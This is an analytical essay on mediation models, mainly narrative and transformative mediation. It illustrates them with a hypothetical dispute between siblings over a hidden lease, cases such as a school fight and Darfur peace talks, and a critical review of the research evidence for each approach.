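The objection is much stronger when one person has attacked another. In *Coming to Terms with Violence and Resistance*, Todd and Wade (2004), two therapists who work with victims, analyse a passage in which the jazz musician Miles Davis describes hitting his wife, Frances. Davis writes that he loved her so much that he found himself jealous, and that he knocked her down "before I realized what had happened". Todd and Wade point out that he presents the violence as caused by jealousy, and the jealousy as caused by love. The phrase "what had happened" leaves out who did it. When Davis adds that he felt bad every time he hit her, he shifts the topic from her injuries to his feelings.

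Davis had no narrative therapist, but he had already done much of what externalizing involves. He had named jealousy as a force, explained when it entered his life, and described effects that he disliked. Carey and Russell even list jealousy among the typical names for an externalized problem. A mediator who asked the couple what jealousy had been doing to them both would have supported his excuse.

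White knew of the danger and developed a separate way of working with violent men. In *The Responsibilities* (White, 2011), he puts the safety of women and children first, and takes steps to protect them before the conversations start. He then asks the man what methods someone could use to dominate a family, and what attitudes men use to justify it. The man says where he has seen these methods and attitudes before he says which he has used himself and rates, from one to ten, how far he has used them. Next they trace the consequences for everyone involved. White thinks an apology is meaningless until the man sees those consequences as significant.

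White calls such men recruits to a culture of domination, since they did not invent its methods, but he insists that each man is still responsible for his own acts. The conversation is meant to lead the man to take responsibility rather than start from it, because White thinks a man who identifies as "an abusive man" cannot take responsibility for abuse. "Cannot" is too strong, since people sometimes condemn their own character and also make amends. Still, a man can less easily evade responsibility when he is shown particular acts he chose than when he is told he is abusive.

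This procedure answers the objection better than the general reply does, but few of its safeguards exist in ordinary mediation. The therapist knows the usual ways of minimising and shifting blame, and names them when they occur. The man has to propose how to make amends, his partner can reject his proposal, and the process does not go ahead if the women do not wish to take part. Carey and Russell also warn that it is not enough to externalize "violence" and hope for responsibility. A mediator who sees the two people together for an afternoon and has undertaken to favour neither should not treat an assault as something that came between them.

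Semeschuk (2026), in *Narrative Practice as a Way of Attending to Gender Politics*, quotes White asking what effects interpretations of men's violence have on women's lives. White said that some interpretations encouraged women to take responsibility for the abuse and to persevere with the men. Externalizing has to be judged by the same question. If talking about "the jealousy" leads Frances to try harder not to provoke it, using that name does harm, however much better Davis feels.

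Todd and Wade make a further criticism of clinical writing about violence in general, which also applies to mapping effects. They argue that questions about effects make a victim into "a passive site of damage" and conceal how she resisted. They would ask how she responded. This goes a little too far as a criticism of narrative practice, because Solveig's account of what Suspicion did to her led her to a firm judgement of her own. But in milder cases, it would be useful to ask about responses as well as effects. For example, asking Dana what she did when she found out about the lease would present her as someone who acted.

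### Who chooses the name

Suppose Ravi wants to call the problem "the silence" and Dana wants to call it "the deception". Two people can share a silence without either intending it, so the mediator can ask what made it hard to speak and, before long, whether Dana had also been silent about anything. If they talk about the deception, one person has deceived the other, so the questions will be about what Ravi said during those weeks, what he let Dana believe and what she decided as a result. Both words fit the facts, but "the silence" favours Ravi because it leaves out that he meant her not to know.

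"The distrust" is also biased, although it looks like a fair compromise. It names Dana's reaction but not what she reacted to, so success would mean that she trusted Ravi again whether or not he had earned it. "The conflict" is even vaguer, and it implies that both of them contributed, which is one of the matters in dispute.

Narrative practitioners' main safeguard is the party's consent. Findlay recommends building the problem's name from the client's own words and asking the client to accept or veto it, on the principle that people have a right to be known by their own descriptions. This works fairly well in therapy with one person, but in mediation both parties have that right, and a name taken from Ravi's words may be unfair to Dana.

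A veto is also weaker than it seems, as a transcript in Winslade and Pangborn's article illustrates. Winslade was coaching Jocelyn, a supervisor whose former equal had become her acting boss. She had called the relationship "oppressive", and two staff members had told her he was bullying or harassing them. When asked to describe what was going on, she said it was almost like a sibling, and hesitated. Winslade suggested "Sibling rivalry?" She half agreed, then said it was almost about a tension. A little later he referred to "what you described before as a sibling rivalry".

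The article treats the choice of name as unimportant, because either name turns the problem into an "it". But "rivalry" suggests two people competing on roughly equal terms, and Jocelyn was complaining about someone with authority over her. Winslade had discussed that authority with her shortly before, but he left it out of his phrase, which he then credited to her.

White was more candid about his own influence. In his book with Morgan, he says that most of the metaphors in his work came from his clients, but that he played "a significant role" in selecting among them. If a child talked about both beating Mr Mischief and getting his life back from him, White would usually take up the second phrase, because he worried about the consequences of routinely using the language of battle. So a conversation can follow the therapist's preferences even when it uses only the client's words. Mediators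 have the same power, and the American Bar Association warned that parties tend to take a neutral's words at face value.

One remedy is to use more than one name for the problem. Carey and Russell accept that a family of five may have five definitions of the problem, provided they can agree to work on one at a time, and Løge worked with two. Dana could talk about what the deception has done to her, and Ravi about what the silence did to him. The mediator would have to use each word with the person who chose it, and not merge them into something smoother. If they need a common term, "the hidden lease" may be the best available, because it is plain enough for both to accept and will keep reminding them who hid the lease.

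## Building an alternative story, and what is known of its results

Once Dana and Ravi have named the problem and explained why they object to it, they have a little common ground. Ravi does not want to be a brother whose sister has to check up on him, and Dana wants to sleep. But their only account of their relationship is still the one in which she checks up on him. The mediator tries to help them build an alternative story, also called a counter story, from events and wishes that the conflict story leaves out.

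Williams and Winslade (2010), in *Co-authoring New Relationships at School through Narrative Mediation*, describe building an alternative story as rescuing one that the parties have lost sight of. On this view, the mediator does not need to make anything up. The hard part is finding material that both parties recognise and developing it enough that it still seems true when they get home.

### Listening for an opening

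A mediator who practises double listening listens for signs of another story within the complaint itself, where they can usually be found. When Dana says that Ravi is a liar who has always walked all over her, she also shows that honesty matters to her and that she expected a say in the business. A mediator who heard both the accusation and these expectations could ask, "When he does tell you things, what difference does it make?" If Dana can answer, she was exaggerating when she said "always".

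An opening is anything the conflict story cannot easily explain. It may be an event, a wish, an act of cooperation, or something a person could have done but didn't. Narrative therapists call these exceptions "unique outcomes", and *Therapeutic comparison in psychological capital* lists finding them as one of the therapy's main techniques.

Kure and Winslade (2010), in *A Narrative Approach to Working with an Organization in Conflict*, suggest asking people who dislike a problem's effects how they would prefer their colleagues to act, and then asking for an example from everyday life. The example is the important part because a wish for something like more respect is easy to state but vague. Someone who can describe a day when they got more respect has to fit that day into their account of the conflict.

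The nine days after the flood are the obvious opening at the café, but Dana may be right if she says that Ravi was only protecting his money. The mediator can test this by asking who decided to open on the first morning and what happened when they disagreed. If Ravi rang Dana before he hired a pump, and gave way when she wanted to feed the neighbours with stock they could have sold, self-interest does not explain much of what he did. But if he gave the orders while she mopped the floor, the flood belongs in the conflict story, and the mediator should look elsewhere for an opening.

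Parties can also use good memories against each other. In *Micro dynamics in mediation*, Boserup (2014) used a role-played dispute between separated parents, Karsten and Olga, over where their two children should live. In the narrative version, the mediator asked whether they remembered a time when things were going well. Both did, but Karsten found it hard to believe that Olga could change so much, and Olga replied that he was the one who had changed. It might have helped to ask what each of them had done to make those years pleasant, since that question does not invite blame.

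### From one event to a story

Dana could accept everything good about the flood and still call it a lucky week. As Kure and Winslade point out, a chronological list of events is not a narrative, so somebody has to connect them. The parties do this in a conversation called *re-authoring*. The mediator moves between questions about what happened, what it meant to the people involved and what could happen next.

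The mediator might ask Dana what Ravi did during the flood that she would want from a business partner. She might say that he told her the bad news every evening, including what the repairs would cost. The mediator could then ask Ravi how Dana took the news, and he might remember that she made a list instead of shouting. Ravi hid the lease because he feared she would refuse, and what happened during the flood is evidence against that fear as well as against her accusation.

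Next, the mediator looks for similar events. Asked "When else have you two dealt with bad news like that?", Dana and Ravi might remember going through the lease on the first café together, line by line, before either of them signed. Two events, years apart, are harder to dismiss as luck than one. They also suggest a theme: the two of them do well when both know the worst. The hidden lease fits this theme, because for six weeks only one of them knew about it, and it went badly. Ravi's deception is still part of the story and still wrong, but it now looks like a departure from something he and Dana know how to do, and no longer like proof of what he is.

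The mediator might extend the theme with a question about the future, such as "If you decided about the second site the way you got through the flood, what would you do on Monday?" Ravi might offer to bring the figures he has been avoiding. Williams and Winslade advise mediators to negotiate terms only when the parties have an alternative story to build on, and not straight after they have told the conflict story. If Dana negotiated while she still saw Ravi as a liar, she would presumably want terms for policing him.

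The two might still end up with the same rule about signatures that a problem-solving mediator would have helped them write. Narrative mediators would expect them to follow it more willingly if they saw it as a return to an old habit. That prediction is plausible, but it would need testing.

Other people can help keep a new story going. In organisational conflicts, Kure and Winslade have colleagues interview each other in pairs and summarise the interviews for everyone. Small groups of listeners, whom narrative therapists call *outsider witnesses*, then respond in four steps. They pick out an expression they noticed, offer an image of the person who used it, such as a lioness fighting for her patients, describe what it reminds them of in their own working lives, and say how it has changed their thinking. Some teams would find this very uncomfortable, but the reasoning is sensible, because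 people can more easily maintain a new account of themselves if colleagues have heard it and act on it. A mediator at the café could do something similar by asking Dana and Ravi what their staff saw during the nine days.

### Writing it down

Most kinds of mediators write down what the parties agree to do. Narrative mediators also like to record what the parties have come to understand, sometimes before there is any agreement. Williams and Winslade argue that written words have more authority than spoken ones and stay in people's minds longer. They want the record to use the parties' own language, because they expect people to act on reasons they recognise as their own.

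Dana will remember the conflict story without a note, but she may forget the alternative story, which she and Ravi put together only that afternoon. They might write: "In the flood we told each other bad news the same day. Ravi didn't do that with the lease. We both want to do it from now on." This keeps the deception in the story and makes clear who was responsible for it. At a second meeting, the mediator could use the note to ask, for example, when they last told each other bad news and how it went.

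A written note can also commit the parties to an account before they have had time to doubt it, and someone who signs in a generous mood may regret it later that day. The risk is smaller if the parties write the note themselves and know that they can change it.

### A fight at a New Zealand school

Williams and Winslade illustrate the method with a mediation that Williams, a school counsellor, conducted at a New Zealand high school and recounts from his own point of view. Two boys, whom the article calls Jackson and Jerome, came to his office after Jerome had grabbed Jackson by the collar and a teacher had separated them. They sat on opposite sides of the room without looking at each other. Williams told them they were not in trouble. He said he had studied fights for years and guessed that this one had crept up on them both. This wording let him talk about the fight without blaming either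 boy.

Jerome gave his account first. He had come round a corner with his friends, and Jackson had looked at him. Jerome's friends thought Jackson wanted a fight and asked Jerome whether he was going to "smash him". Jerome was not sure, but he went up to Jackson, took him by the collar and asked if he wanted to fight. Jackson said no, but Jerome was certain he was lying.

Williams asked Jackson whether he had been. Jackson said no, he was a boxer, and his club would suspend him for fighting at school. He had won all 21 of his bouts, 19 of them by knockout. Williams noticed slight surprise on Jerome's face. Jackson then said of the look that he had been sitting on a bench with the sun in his eyes, thought he recognised Jerome from his last school, and squinted. He repeated that he was not allowed to fight.

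Williams heard this remark as an opening. He asked, "What held you back from fighting him, apart from what your club said?" Jackson mentioned his parents, his wish to stay at school, and his girlfriend, who had said she would leave him. Williams asked about other rules and suggested that children might have their own rule that you have to fight anyone who asks for a fight. Jackson, who wanted to be an architect, replied that it was just something you had to do, "but I don't buy it!"

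The account changed when Williams asked Jerome whether hearing this had changed anything. Jerome said he had found out Jackson did not want to fight him, so it would be a boring fight. Earlier, he had thought Jackson was lying about this. He added that his family would be angry if they knew, and that he hoped to become an accountant. Williams asked, "What would happen to your future if you got sidetracked by fighting?" Jerome looked at the floor and said it wouldn't happen. Williams stretched out his hands and described two nameplates on a building, one for Jerome the accountant and one for Jackson the architect, and both boys smiled.

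Williams next talked about pressure from other people. He wondered aloud whether some boys had known of Jackson's reputation and wanted Jerome to test him, and asked what Jerome could tell his friends now. Jerome said he would tell them that Jackson was all right and that they had sorted it out. On a whiteboard, under the heading "Brilliant excuses to resist fighting", Williams listed the boys' reasons: school, club and family rules, the danger to their futures, the people who did not want them to fight, and the fact that it would not be a proper fight.

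He proposed turning the list into a contract, and each boy added a line saying the matter was over and signed it. Then Jackson, without prompting, apologised for looking at Jerome. Jerome apologised too and said he shouldn't let other people pressure him. They hugged, and on their way back to class they stopped to apologise to the deputy principal. A year later, one of the boys said they had been good friends ever since. School records showed no disciplinary trouble for either of them in that year.

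This was a good result, and the follow-up makes the case more informative than most anecdotes, but its cause is less clear. Williams and Winslade credit the counter story that grew out of the boys' reasons for not fighting. They also argue that mediators do better to explore a conflict's effects than its causes. Yet the immediate cause of this fight was a misunderstood look, which Jackson explained when Williams asked him what had happened. Jerome also learned that he had picked on an undefeated boxer. Any competent mediator, or any teacher who heard both boys out, might have brought out these facts. The questions about reasons and futures may do more to explain why the boys became friends rather than just avoiding each other.

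Williams also contributed much of the story himself. He introduced the children's rule, the test and the nameplates, and chose the heading for the list, though the theme of pressure had a basis in what Jerome had said about his friends. The exchange of apologies is more troubling, because Jackson had done nothing except squint, and Williams was startled to hear him apologise. Both boys apparently felt they should say sorry because the fight had "crept up" on them both.

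Jackson and Jerome hardly knew each other, so their conflict story was days old and much of it came from their friends, while Dana and Ravi's goes back to childhood. Williams and Winslade accept that school counsellors often face far more intractable conflicts. They offer the case to inspire others, and say that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet studied this kind of work systematically.

### Studies of the method

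Kure and Winslade, writing in the same year, were more confident, stating that a number of studies have shown narrative practices to be useful in conflicts between two parties. Winslade was an author or editor of all four works they cite for this.

Winslade's 2003 thesis examines the method most closely. He analysed transcripts of two filmed role-plays in which four people played the parties. His co-author Monk, who had set up the exercise at San Diego State University, appeared as a mediator. Winslade adapted critical discourse analysis, which studies how people's words reflect and reinforce social assumptions and power, to follow the roles that speakers took up and offered each other. He used one transcript to show how a mediator can work with these roles and the other to trace how they shifted during the conversation. He concluded that people can change their position within a discourse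 in a single conversation, although they cannot change the discourse itself. He also considered narrative mediation an "ethical and effective practice".

The transcripts can support the conclusion about positions, and readers can check his interpretation against the words, but the transcripts cannot show that the method is effective. The role-players had no lease or child at stake and no dispute to return to when the filming ended. The mediator and the analyst had developed the method together, and the analyst judged success by the kind of shift the method is meant to produce. Reliance on role-play is a common weakness in this field. Stokoe observes that most research on mediation uses simulations or people's later accounts, and that far less examines real sessions.

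Kure and Winslade studied a real conflict at a Danish centre for treating muscular pain, where a team of five specialists and two secretaries were frustrated with how they made decisions. Kure interviewed all seven twice, attended staff meetings and ran a two-day seminar using narrative practices. He and Winslade concluded that the team's belief in professional equality made it hard for anyone to speak as an expert. One member, Thomas, knew from experience that a certain type of patient needed help with physical exercises, but felt he could only "peep like a bird".

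This diagnosis is perceptive, because people with useful knowledge seem to have kept quiet out of respect for an admirable principle. But Kure and Winslade do not report whether Thomas spoke up more after the seminar or whether the team's decisions improved. They consider demonstrating the practices in detail beyond the scope of their article. The case therefore supports their account of how the conflict worked but provides no evidence about the remedy's effect.

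*A Reformulated Model of Narrative Mediation of Emerging Culture Conflict* (Christian, 2014) applies the method to much more dangerous disputes. Christian, then a US Army officer, advised the African Union's ceasefire commission in Darfur from July 2004 to February 2005 and helped mediate between the Fur, Zaghawa, Masalit and Rizeigat tribes. He separates a community's historical narrative, which carries its identity and is not negotiable, from the conflict story within it, which people can change. For example, he might ask the parties which elements of their stories their fathers would most want them to preserve. This lets people give up part of a story without feeling they are betraying the dead.

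In one village in western Darfur, the two sides refused to meet on each other's ground, so they came to the mediators' house. Christian's team had each side begin by reading out a list of its dead and injured from the latest attacks. He reports that the room fell silent. The villagers still looked enraged, but they did not denounce each other, and they accepted the other side's presence. In this case the opening came from grief that each side could recognise in its enemy, so neither had to remember a time when they had cooperated.

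Christian later writes that this session prevented an attack, but he does not explain how he knows one would have happened. He mediated the session, is the only person to have reported on it, and had no similar village for comparison. He also says that people in Darfur began to reconsider their attitudes to the other side only when loss and trauma had made the conflict ripe for resolution, so exhaustion might explain some of what he attributes to the method. He calls Winslade and Monk's model widely validated, which goes well beyond the published evidence.

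Boserup comes closest to comparing narrative mediation with other models. He repeatedly staged Karsten and Olga's dispute, with students from several continents, in systemic (a form of problem-solving), transformative and narrative styles. Observers noticed differences between them, and the people playing the parents reported real feelings that varied with the style. Boserup concludes that different styles lead to different outcomes. He may well be right, but he gives no figures for agreements, satisfaction or anything else, so his article cannot show which style worked better or at what.

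### Evidence from therapy

Researchers have tested narrative therapy much more thoroughly than narrative mediation. *The Efficacy of the Narrative Therapy Approach in Reducing Couples’ Conflicts* (Hamidi, Bahari and colleagues, 2016) reports the trial most relevant to mediation, which studied 35 couples who had come to a psychology clinic about marital conflict. Seventeen couples were randomly assigned to eight sessions of narrative group therapy and 18 to an untreated control group. Fifteen couples in each group finished. The sessions included most of the steps that narrative mediators use. The couples told their stories before an audience, separated the problem from the person, named the problem, described times they had stood up to it and finally built an alternative story.

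All of them completed a 54-item questionnaire about conflict before and after the sessions. The treated group's average score fell from 140.8 to 109.4, while the untreated group's barely changed, from 152.2 to 152.4. The 31-point drop is large, since the standard deviation of the treated group's initial scores was about 23. Cooperation also improved.

The trial has serious weaknesses. The two groups differed by 11 points before treatment, although the analysis adjusted for starting scores. The couples rated themselves and knew whether they had received therapy. Those who received it spent eight sessions with a counsellor and other couples in similar trouble, which might have helped regardless of the counsellor's theory. Hamidi and colleagues did not include another treatment that could separate the effect of the narrative method from that of attention, and they did not follow the couples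 up.

Even a better trial of couples therapy would apply only partly to Dana and Ravi. Couples who seek therapy usually want to improve the relationship, whereas a party to a mediation may want money, an apology or a way out. Eight sessions of therapy also allow much more practice than an afternoon of mediation. A lower conflict score does not show whether two people can make a fair decision about a lease.

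Most other trials of narrative therapy are further removed from mediation because they concern one person's symptoms. *Effectiveness of narrative therapy for depressive symptoms in adults with somatic disorders* (2024) pooled studies of 4,879 people with physical illnesses. The standardised mean difference, the gap between the average scores of the treated and comparison groups divided by the spread of the scores, was 1.64 in favour of therapy. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average treated patient would have had milder symptoms than about 95 per cent of the comparison group. Few psychological treatments have effects nearly this large, which is a reason to be suspicious of the result. The reviewers rated the evidence as low in quality and noted that most of the studies were Chinese.

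*Narrative interventions for persons with mental disorders* (2025) covers 36 studies and reports consistent reductions in symptoms of trauma, depression and anxiety, with small to large effects. But 14 of the studies tested narrative exposure therapy, a trauma treatment that did not come from White and Epston, and another 13 tested reminiscence therapy or a therapy that combines narrative and cognitive methods. So at most nine studies tested anything close to the therapy from which narrative mediators took their methods. Participants said in interviews that they valued changes in their identity, but researchers seldom measured these changes. The same gap would matter in mediation, since narrative mediators try to change how people understand themselves and each other.

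Results for particular groups are mixed. *Effectiveness of Group Narrative Therapy on Depression, Quality of Life, and Anxiety*, a randomised trial with people addicted to amphetamines, found that depression and anxiety fell but quality of life did not change. *Health Side Story* (2025), a review of 24 publications on narrative therapy for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, judged the evidence for its effectiveness to be of unsatisfactory quality.

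### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of narrative mediation as of December 2026. Hansen (2004) called for research on narrative mediation's efficacy in *The Narrative Approach to Mediation*. *Family mediation* (2010) likewise found little research on the relative benefits of any of the main types of mediation.

Such a trial would be feasible. In *Effectiveness of Parent–Child Mediation in Improving Family Functioning*, Tucker, Edelen and Huang (2016) randomly assigned 111 families to mediation or a waiting list and surveyed them three times over 12 weeks. The study found little sign of benefit, except that parents in the mediation group reported a greater fall in their children's delinquency. This was a pilot study of one community programme, so it does not show that mediation fails. It also illustrates why a control group is useful, since some families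 will improve without mediation, and a mediator who saw only the treated families might attribute that improvement to mediation.

Transformative mediation has a broader evidence base, because a team led by Lisa Bingham studied the US Postal Service's programme over ten years. Most participants said that the other person had listened to them and that they had learned more about that person's point of view. But Bush and Folger acknowledge that these data are mostly self-reports from parties and mediators, that the researchers did not record or observe sessions to document changes in interaction, and that the field needs better studies.

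Researchers therefore do not know whether narrative mediation leads to more agreements than other kinds of mediation, or to longer-lasting ones. They also do not know whether it repairs relationships better than another model would, or better than time alone. They have not established which of its steps matter, how long an alternative story lasts after the final session, or which disputes suit the method. Nor have they measured how often it does harm, for example by persuading someone to trust a person who will deceive them again.

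Federman (2016), in *Narrative Approaches to Understanding and Responding to Conflict*, suggests evaluating narrative work by tracking shifts in how people talk over time. Researchers who did this with recordings of real sessions would learn more than they can from role-plays. They would also need to check what the parties did afterwards. Dana might stop calling Ravi a liar by the end of the session, but a researcher would have to return months later to find out whether he was showing her the leases before signing them.

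## How the two kinds of mediator answer the same words

The differences between the models become clear when each kind of mediator has to answer the same words. Dana has just said of her brother Ravi, who is sitting across the table, "He's a liar and he has always walked all over me." The mediator has a few seconds to reply.

A problem-solving mediator might say, "So you need reliable information about the business, and a say in the big decisions." This is a *reframing*, a restatement that changes the meaning, emphasis or tone of what someone said. Bush's *Self-Determination, Needs Satisfaction and Moral Growth* lists this softening of harsh language among the usual practices of facilitative mediation, his term for the problem-solving model. The mediator keeps Dana's concern about honesty and control but leaves out Ravi, the insult and the past. The mediator also adds a need that Dana did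 not mention and that Ravi could agree to meet. This saves time if Dana mainly wants a rule about who can sign what, but if she wants somebody to understand that her brother deceived her, she will have to say it again.

A transformative mediator might say, "You're saying he's a liar, and he's always walked all over you." This is a *reflection*, which stays close to the party's own words without softening them. The mediator keeps the whole accusation, including "always", and drops only Dana's angry tone. "You're saying" presents the accusation as her view rather than a finding. But repeating the accusation also emphasizes it, since Ravi has now heard "liar" twice.

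A narrative mediator might ask, "What has the hidden lease been doing to the two of you?" This keeps the event Dana is angry about, and "hidden" makes clear that she did not simply overlook the lease. But the mediator drops "liar", leaves out who hid the lease, and narrows her complaint about a lifetime to one document. The question also implies that the lease has harmed both of them, which Dana did not say and may not believe. In practice, the mediator would probably acknowledge her anger first, as Winslade and Monk recommend in *How to Work with Conflict Stories*.

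Ravi would notice the differences too. He can agree with the problem-solving mediator without admitting anything. With the transformative mediator, he has to hear the accusation again, but the mediator is still talking to Dana and has not asked him to answer it. The narrative mediator invites him to describe his own bad weeks, which might relieve him and infuriate Dana.

### Following the parties

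Bush and Pope (2002), in *Changing the Quality of Conflict Interaction*, explain why a mediator would choose to repeat an insult. Their method starts with close listening, in which the mediator's only goal is to hear what someone is saying or trying to say, but they also train mediators to notice certain signs. A party who asks "What should I do?" probably feels dependent, while one who asks "What do you expect from someone like that?" has closed off the other person's point of view. "I've had enough of this!" could express helplessness or a new decisiveness, and the mediator has to judge from the tone. In Dana's sentence, "walked all over me" signals weakness and "He's a liar" signals self-absorption.

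The mediator then reflects what Dana said, mainly so that Dana can hear it and check whether she means it. She might say, "Well, not always. He showed me every page of the first lease." Or she might say, "Yes, and he did it to our mother as well." Either way, she decides how far the accusation goes. If the mediator had said instead that communication between them had been difficult, Dana would have had no words of her own to correct, and might have spent her next turn repeating the insult.

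Reflection is also meant to help the other party. While the mediator talks with Dana, Ravi can listen from what Bush and Pope consider a safe distance. He may notice something he missed while he was preparing his defence, for instance that she is complaining about more than the lease.

Bush and Pope illustrate this with Susan and Jim Ellis, a sister and brother fighting over their dying father's business. Susan compares the mediator to an "audiovisual mirror". Hearing her own thoughts made her calmer and clearer, and only then could she see Jim without anger clouding her view. The Ellises are a composite of parties Bush and Pope had worked with, so their story shows what the two mediators expect to happen rather than how often it does. Bush and Pope say that, in their experience, people do revise harsh statements after hearing them reflected. It is less certain that a man who has just heard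 himself called a liar will feel safe enough to listen.

Reflection is also harder than it sounds. In one of Boserup's scripts for the role-played dispute between Karsten and Olga, Karsten tells the transformative mediator that he has had enough of a kind of security that puts the children in the marital bed. The mediator replies that he would like to find out how the two of them can talk about the children and "how the children can feel safe". This reply leaves out both the bed and Karsten's anger. Bush and Pope warn against turning anger into a request for change, so by their standard the reply is a reframing.

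When the parties have talked for a while and then pause or get stuck, the mediator offers a summary. Unlike a reflection, which is addressed to one person, a summary is for both parties and covers much more of the conversation. It should include every issue, especially intangible ones like trust, and keep the disagreements in. At the café, the mediator might say, "You've talked about the lease, the money and whether you can trust each other. Dana, you say Ravi lied to you. Ravi, you say she would have refused without listening. You don't agree on what to do about the second site." The mediator could then check in by asking, "Where do you want to go from here?"

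Checking in gives the parties a choice about the conversation without making it for them. Other questions are acceptable if they only invite a party to say more, such as "Is there more you want to say about that?" Bush and Pope do not want mediators to ask questions even to understand the dispute, because the parties already have the information. They are just as careful about silence. A mediator who glances at Ravi when Dana stops talking may pressure him to speak before he is ready.

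All this requires the mediator to resist many impulses to help. Bush and Pope's examples include moving an argument about the past to the future, looking for the "real" issue underneath, and pointing out common ground. They also warn against reassurance. If an employee fears losing a job and ending up on the street, saying that everyone feels that way dismisses the fear. The mediator should instead reflect it, including the words "winding up on the street", and let the employee decide whether to say more.

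Bush and Pope sum up the mediator's job as supporting, but never supplanting, the parties' deliberation and decisions. They apply this to the process as well as the outcome. If Dana wants to discuss the six weeks of silence and Ravi refuses, the mediator doesn't rule on it, and the refusal becomes the next topic. Bush adds that the parties decide whether to have ground rules, and even when to interrupt each other. British family mediators could not go this far, since their code requires them to keep control of the process.

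Bush and Folger call this role "proactively following", meaning that the mediator is constantly engaged but does not lead. They admit that the role is "somewhat paradoxical" and that many mediators who like the model still find it hard to give up control. They also think their early writing contributed to a misunderstanding, because it did not make clear enough that empowerment comes before recognition. Some mediators encouraged recognition at the expense of a party's own choices. A mediator who nudged Dana to consider how frightened Ravi had been would be making this mistake, even if the nudge helped him.

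### Ten hallmarks and nine

In a 1996 article, Bush and Folger listed ten hallmarks of transformative practice. The mediator should:

1. describe the job from the outset in terms of empowerment and recognition;
2. leave responsibility for the outcome with the parties;
3. refuse to judge their views and decisions;
4. be optimistic about their competence and motives;
5. allow them to express emotion, and respond to it;
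6. allow uncertainty, and explore it;
7. concentrate on what is happening between them in the room;
8. respond to what they say about the past;
9. treat the mediation as one point in a longer conflict;
10. count small shifts as success.

Winslade and Monk say that a later version of this article prompted them to work out their own list. They have "many sympathies" with transformative mediators but "some different emphases". Their nine hallmarks of narrative practice are:

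1. assume that people live their lives through stories;
2. avoid explaining people by their essence;
3. listen for more than one story;
4. build an externalizing conversation;
5. treat the problem story as a restraint;
6. listen for the positions that people take and assign;
7. find openings to an alternative story;
8. re-author the story of the relationship;
9. document progress.

Bush and Folger's ten hallmarks mostly describe attitudes and forms of restraint, so a mediator could satisfy nearly all of them while saying very little. Winslade and Monk describe their first two hallmarks as assumptions to bring into the room, but the other seven are things to do, and the last three form a sequence. A narrative mediator who has found an opening therefore knows what to try next, while a transformative mediator waits for the parties to take the next step.

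The lists also conflict in places. A transformative mediator refuses to judge Dana's view of Ravi, whereas a narrative mediator starts by assuming that the problem story is restraining her. The narrative mediator is therefore judging what the view does to her, though not calling it false.

The two models differ more deeply on where change comes from. For Bush and Pope, the critical resource is the strength, decency and compassion that the parties already have as human beings. Boserup therefore classes transformative mediation as a theory of a self with an essence, an idea the narrative model rejects. If Dana's strength is already inside her, the mediator mainly needs to avoid interfering with it, but if it depends on the stories and roles available to her, it matters a great deal whether anyone in the room offers her another one.

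| | Transformative mediation | Narrative mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Better interaction between the parties | A story of the relationship that the parties prefer to the conflict story |
| Theory of conflict | Conflict makes people weak and self-absorbed | Competing stories hold people in narrow roles |
| What the mediator listens for | Weakness, self-absorption and shifts away from them | The conflict story, its roles and traces of another story |
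| What happens to a party's language | The mediator repeats it closely, sting included | The mediator turns labels for people into names for a problem |
| Who introduces content | The parties | The parties, and the mediator through names and questions |
| What counts as success | More clarity, strength or openness, even in small degrees | An alternative story that the parties adopt and act on |

Mediators can evidently learn to work from such a list. Bush and Folger cite research that found the ten hallmarks reflected in the practice of the US Postal Service programme's mediators. Nobody seems to have checked whether narrative mediators' practice reflects the list of nine.

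### What the models share

A problem-solving mediator would see less difference between the two models than appears in the table. Dupuis (2026), in *The Relational Mediation Approach Through the Lens of Intersubjectivity*, treats both as relational models, which assume that people in conflict care about their connection with others as well as their own interests. Dupuis, a Canadian mediator and teacher, also includes insight mediation and nonviolent communication in this group. In insight mediation, the mediator asks what each party cares about and how each came to feel that the other threatened it. In nonviolent communication, the mediator helps people replace judgements with observations, feelings, needs and requests. Dana would learn to say "You signed a lease and didn't tell me for six weeks" instead of "You're a liar".

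Dupuis finds that mediators in all four models treat a party's experience as real for that party and do not try to establish who has the facts right. They try to create an atmosphere of acceptance, because people seldom reconsider anything while under attack. They also hope that the parties will deal with each other better in later disagreements, whatever the subject. This is a fair description of both transformative and narrative practice, and it explains why neither kind of mediator would have begun by asking Dana about signing rules.

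Neither model helps much when people disagree about the facts, as the dispute over Gary's bike showed. Dupuis worries that this makes it harder for the parties to trust each other.

Narrative mediators constantly ask supportive questions about the meaning that parties give to their experience, but Bush and Pope's mediators are not supposed to. They may ask Dana whether she has more to say about being walked over, but not where she got the idea that a brother's silence means contempt. Dupuis therefore overstates the likeness between the models when she says that all four value this kind of questioning.

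### A purpose for the story

Both kinds of mediator have a purpose. A transformative mediator hopes that Dana and Ravi will become stronger and more open to each other, and tells them so in the opening statement. But transformative mediators reject having a purpose for the content, meaning any view of what the parties should discuss, which memories matter or how Dana should see her brother. Bush and Pope want the mediator to help "without pushing, directing or having any agenda for the parties".

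Winslade and Monk have a limited purpose for the content. They hope to change relationships by reshaping stories, so they care whether a conflict story grows or weakens. But they do not decide in advance what the new story will be, and they ask people whether they are happy with where the present story is taking them.

Suppose Ravi mutters, "We got through the flood, didn't we?" and Dana ignores him and goes back to the lease. A transformative mediator might include his remark in the next summary, as one of several things he said, and would let it go if neither of them took it up. A narrative mediator would treat it as an opening and probably return to it, perhaps by asking Dana what she remembers of those nine days. Bush and Pope would see this as steering her towards common ground, which they think does little to bring people together and tends to hide real differences. Winslade and Monk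 could answer that the mediator has asked her a question, not told her that she and Ravi make a good team. But the mediator has still brought the conversation back to the flood after Dana chose to talk about the lease.

The case is harder if Dana calms down and says, "I've thought about it. He lied to me, I can't work with him, and I want to sell my half." A transformative mediator would reflect her words back, check in with them both and regard her clarity as a success. Bush and Folger insist that their model is not meant to save relationships, since people can end one and still treat each other decently. A narrative mediator would probably want to know a little more, because Dana may be deciding from a story that leaves out years of working well together, or from ideas about brothers and money that she has never examined. The mediator might ask what she would be sorry to lose. If she still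 wants to sell after answering, the mediator should accept her decision too.

The two kinds of mediator agree that Dana decides, but they disagree about whether the mediator may first suggest something for her to consider. Bush and Pope ask how a mediator could know what is best for the parties, "as an outsider to their lives". Bush also argues that people recover their sense of competence by actually making decisions, which implies that even a useful question has a drawback if the mediator chose its subject. This argument is especially persuasive in Dana's case because she is complaining that somebody else keeps deciding things for her, and a mediator who picks her topics does the same on a small scale.

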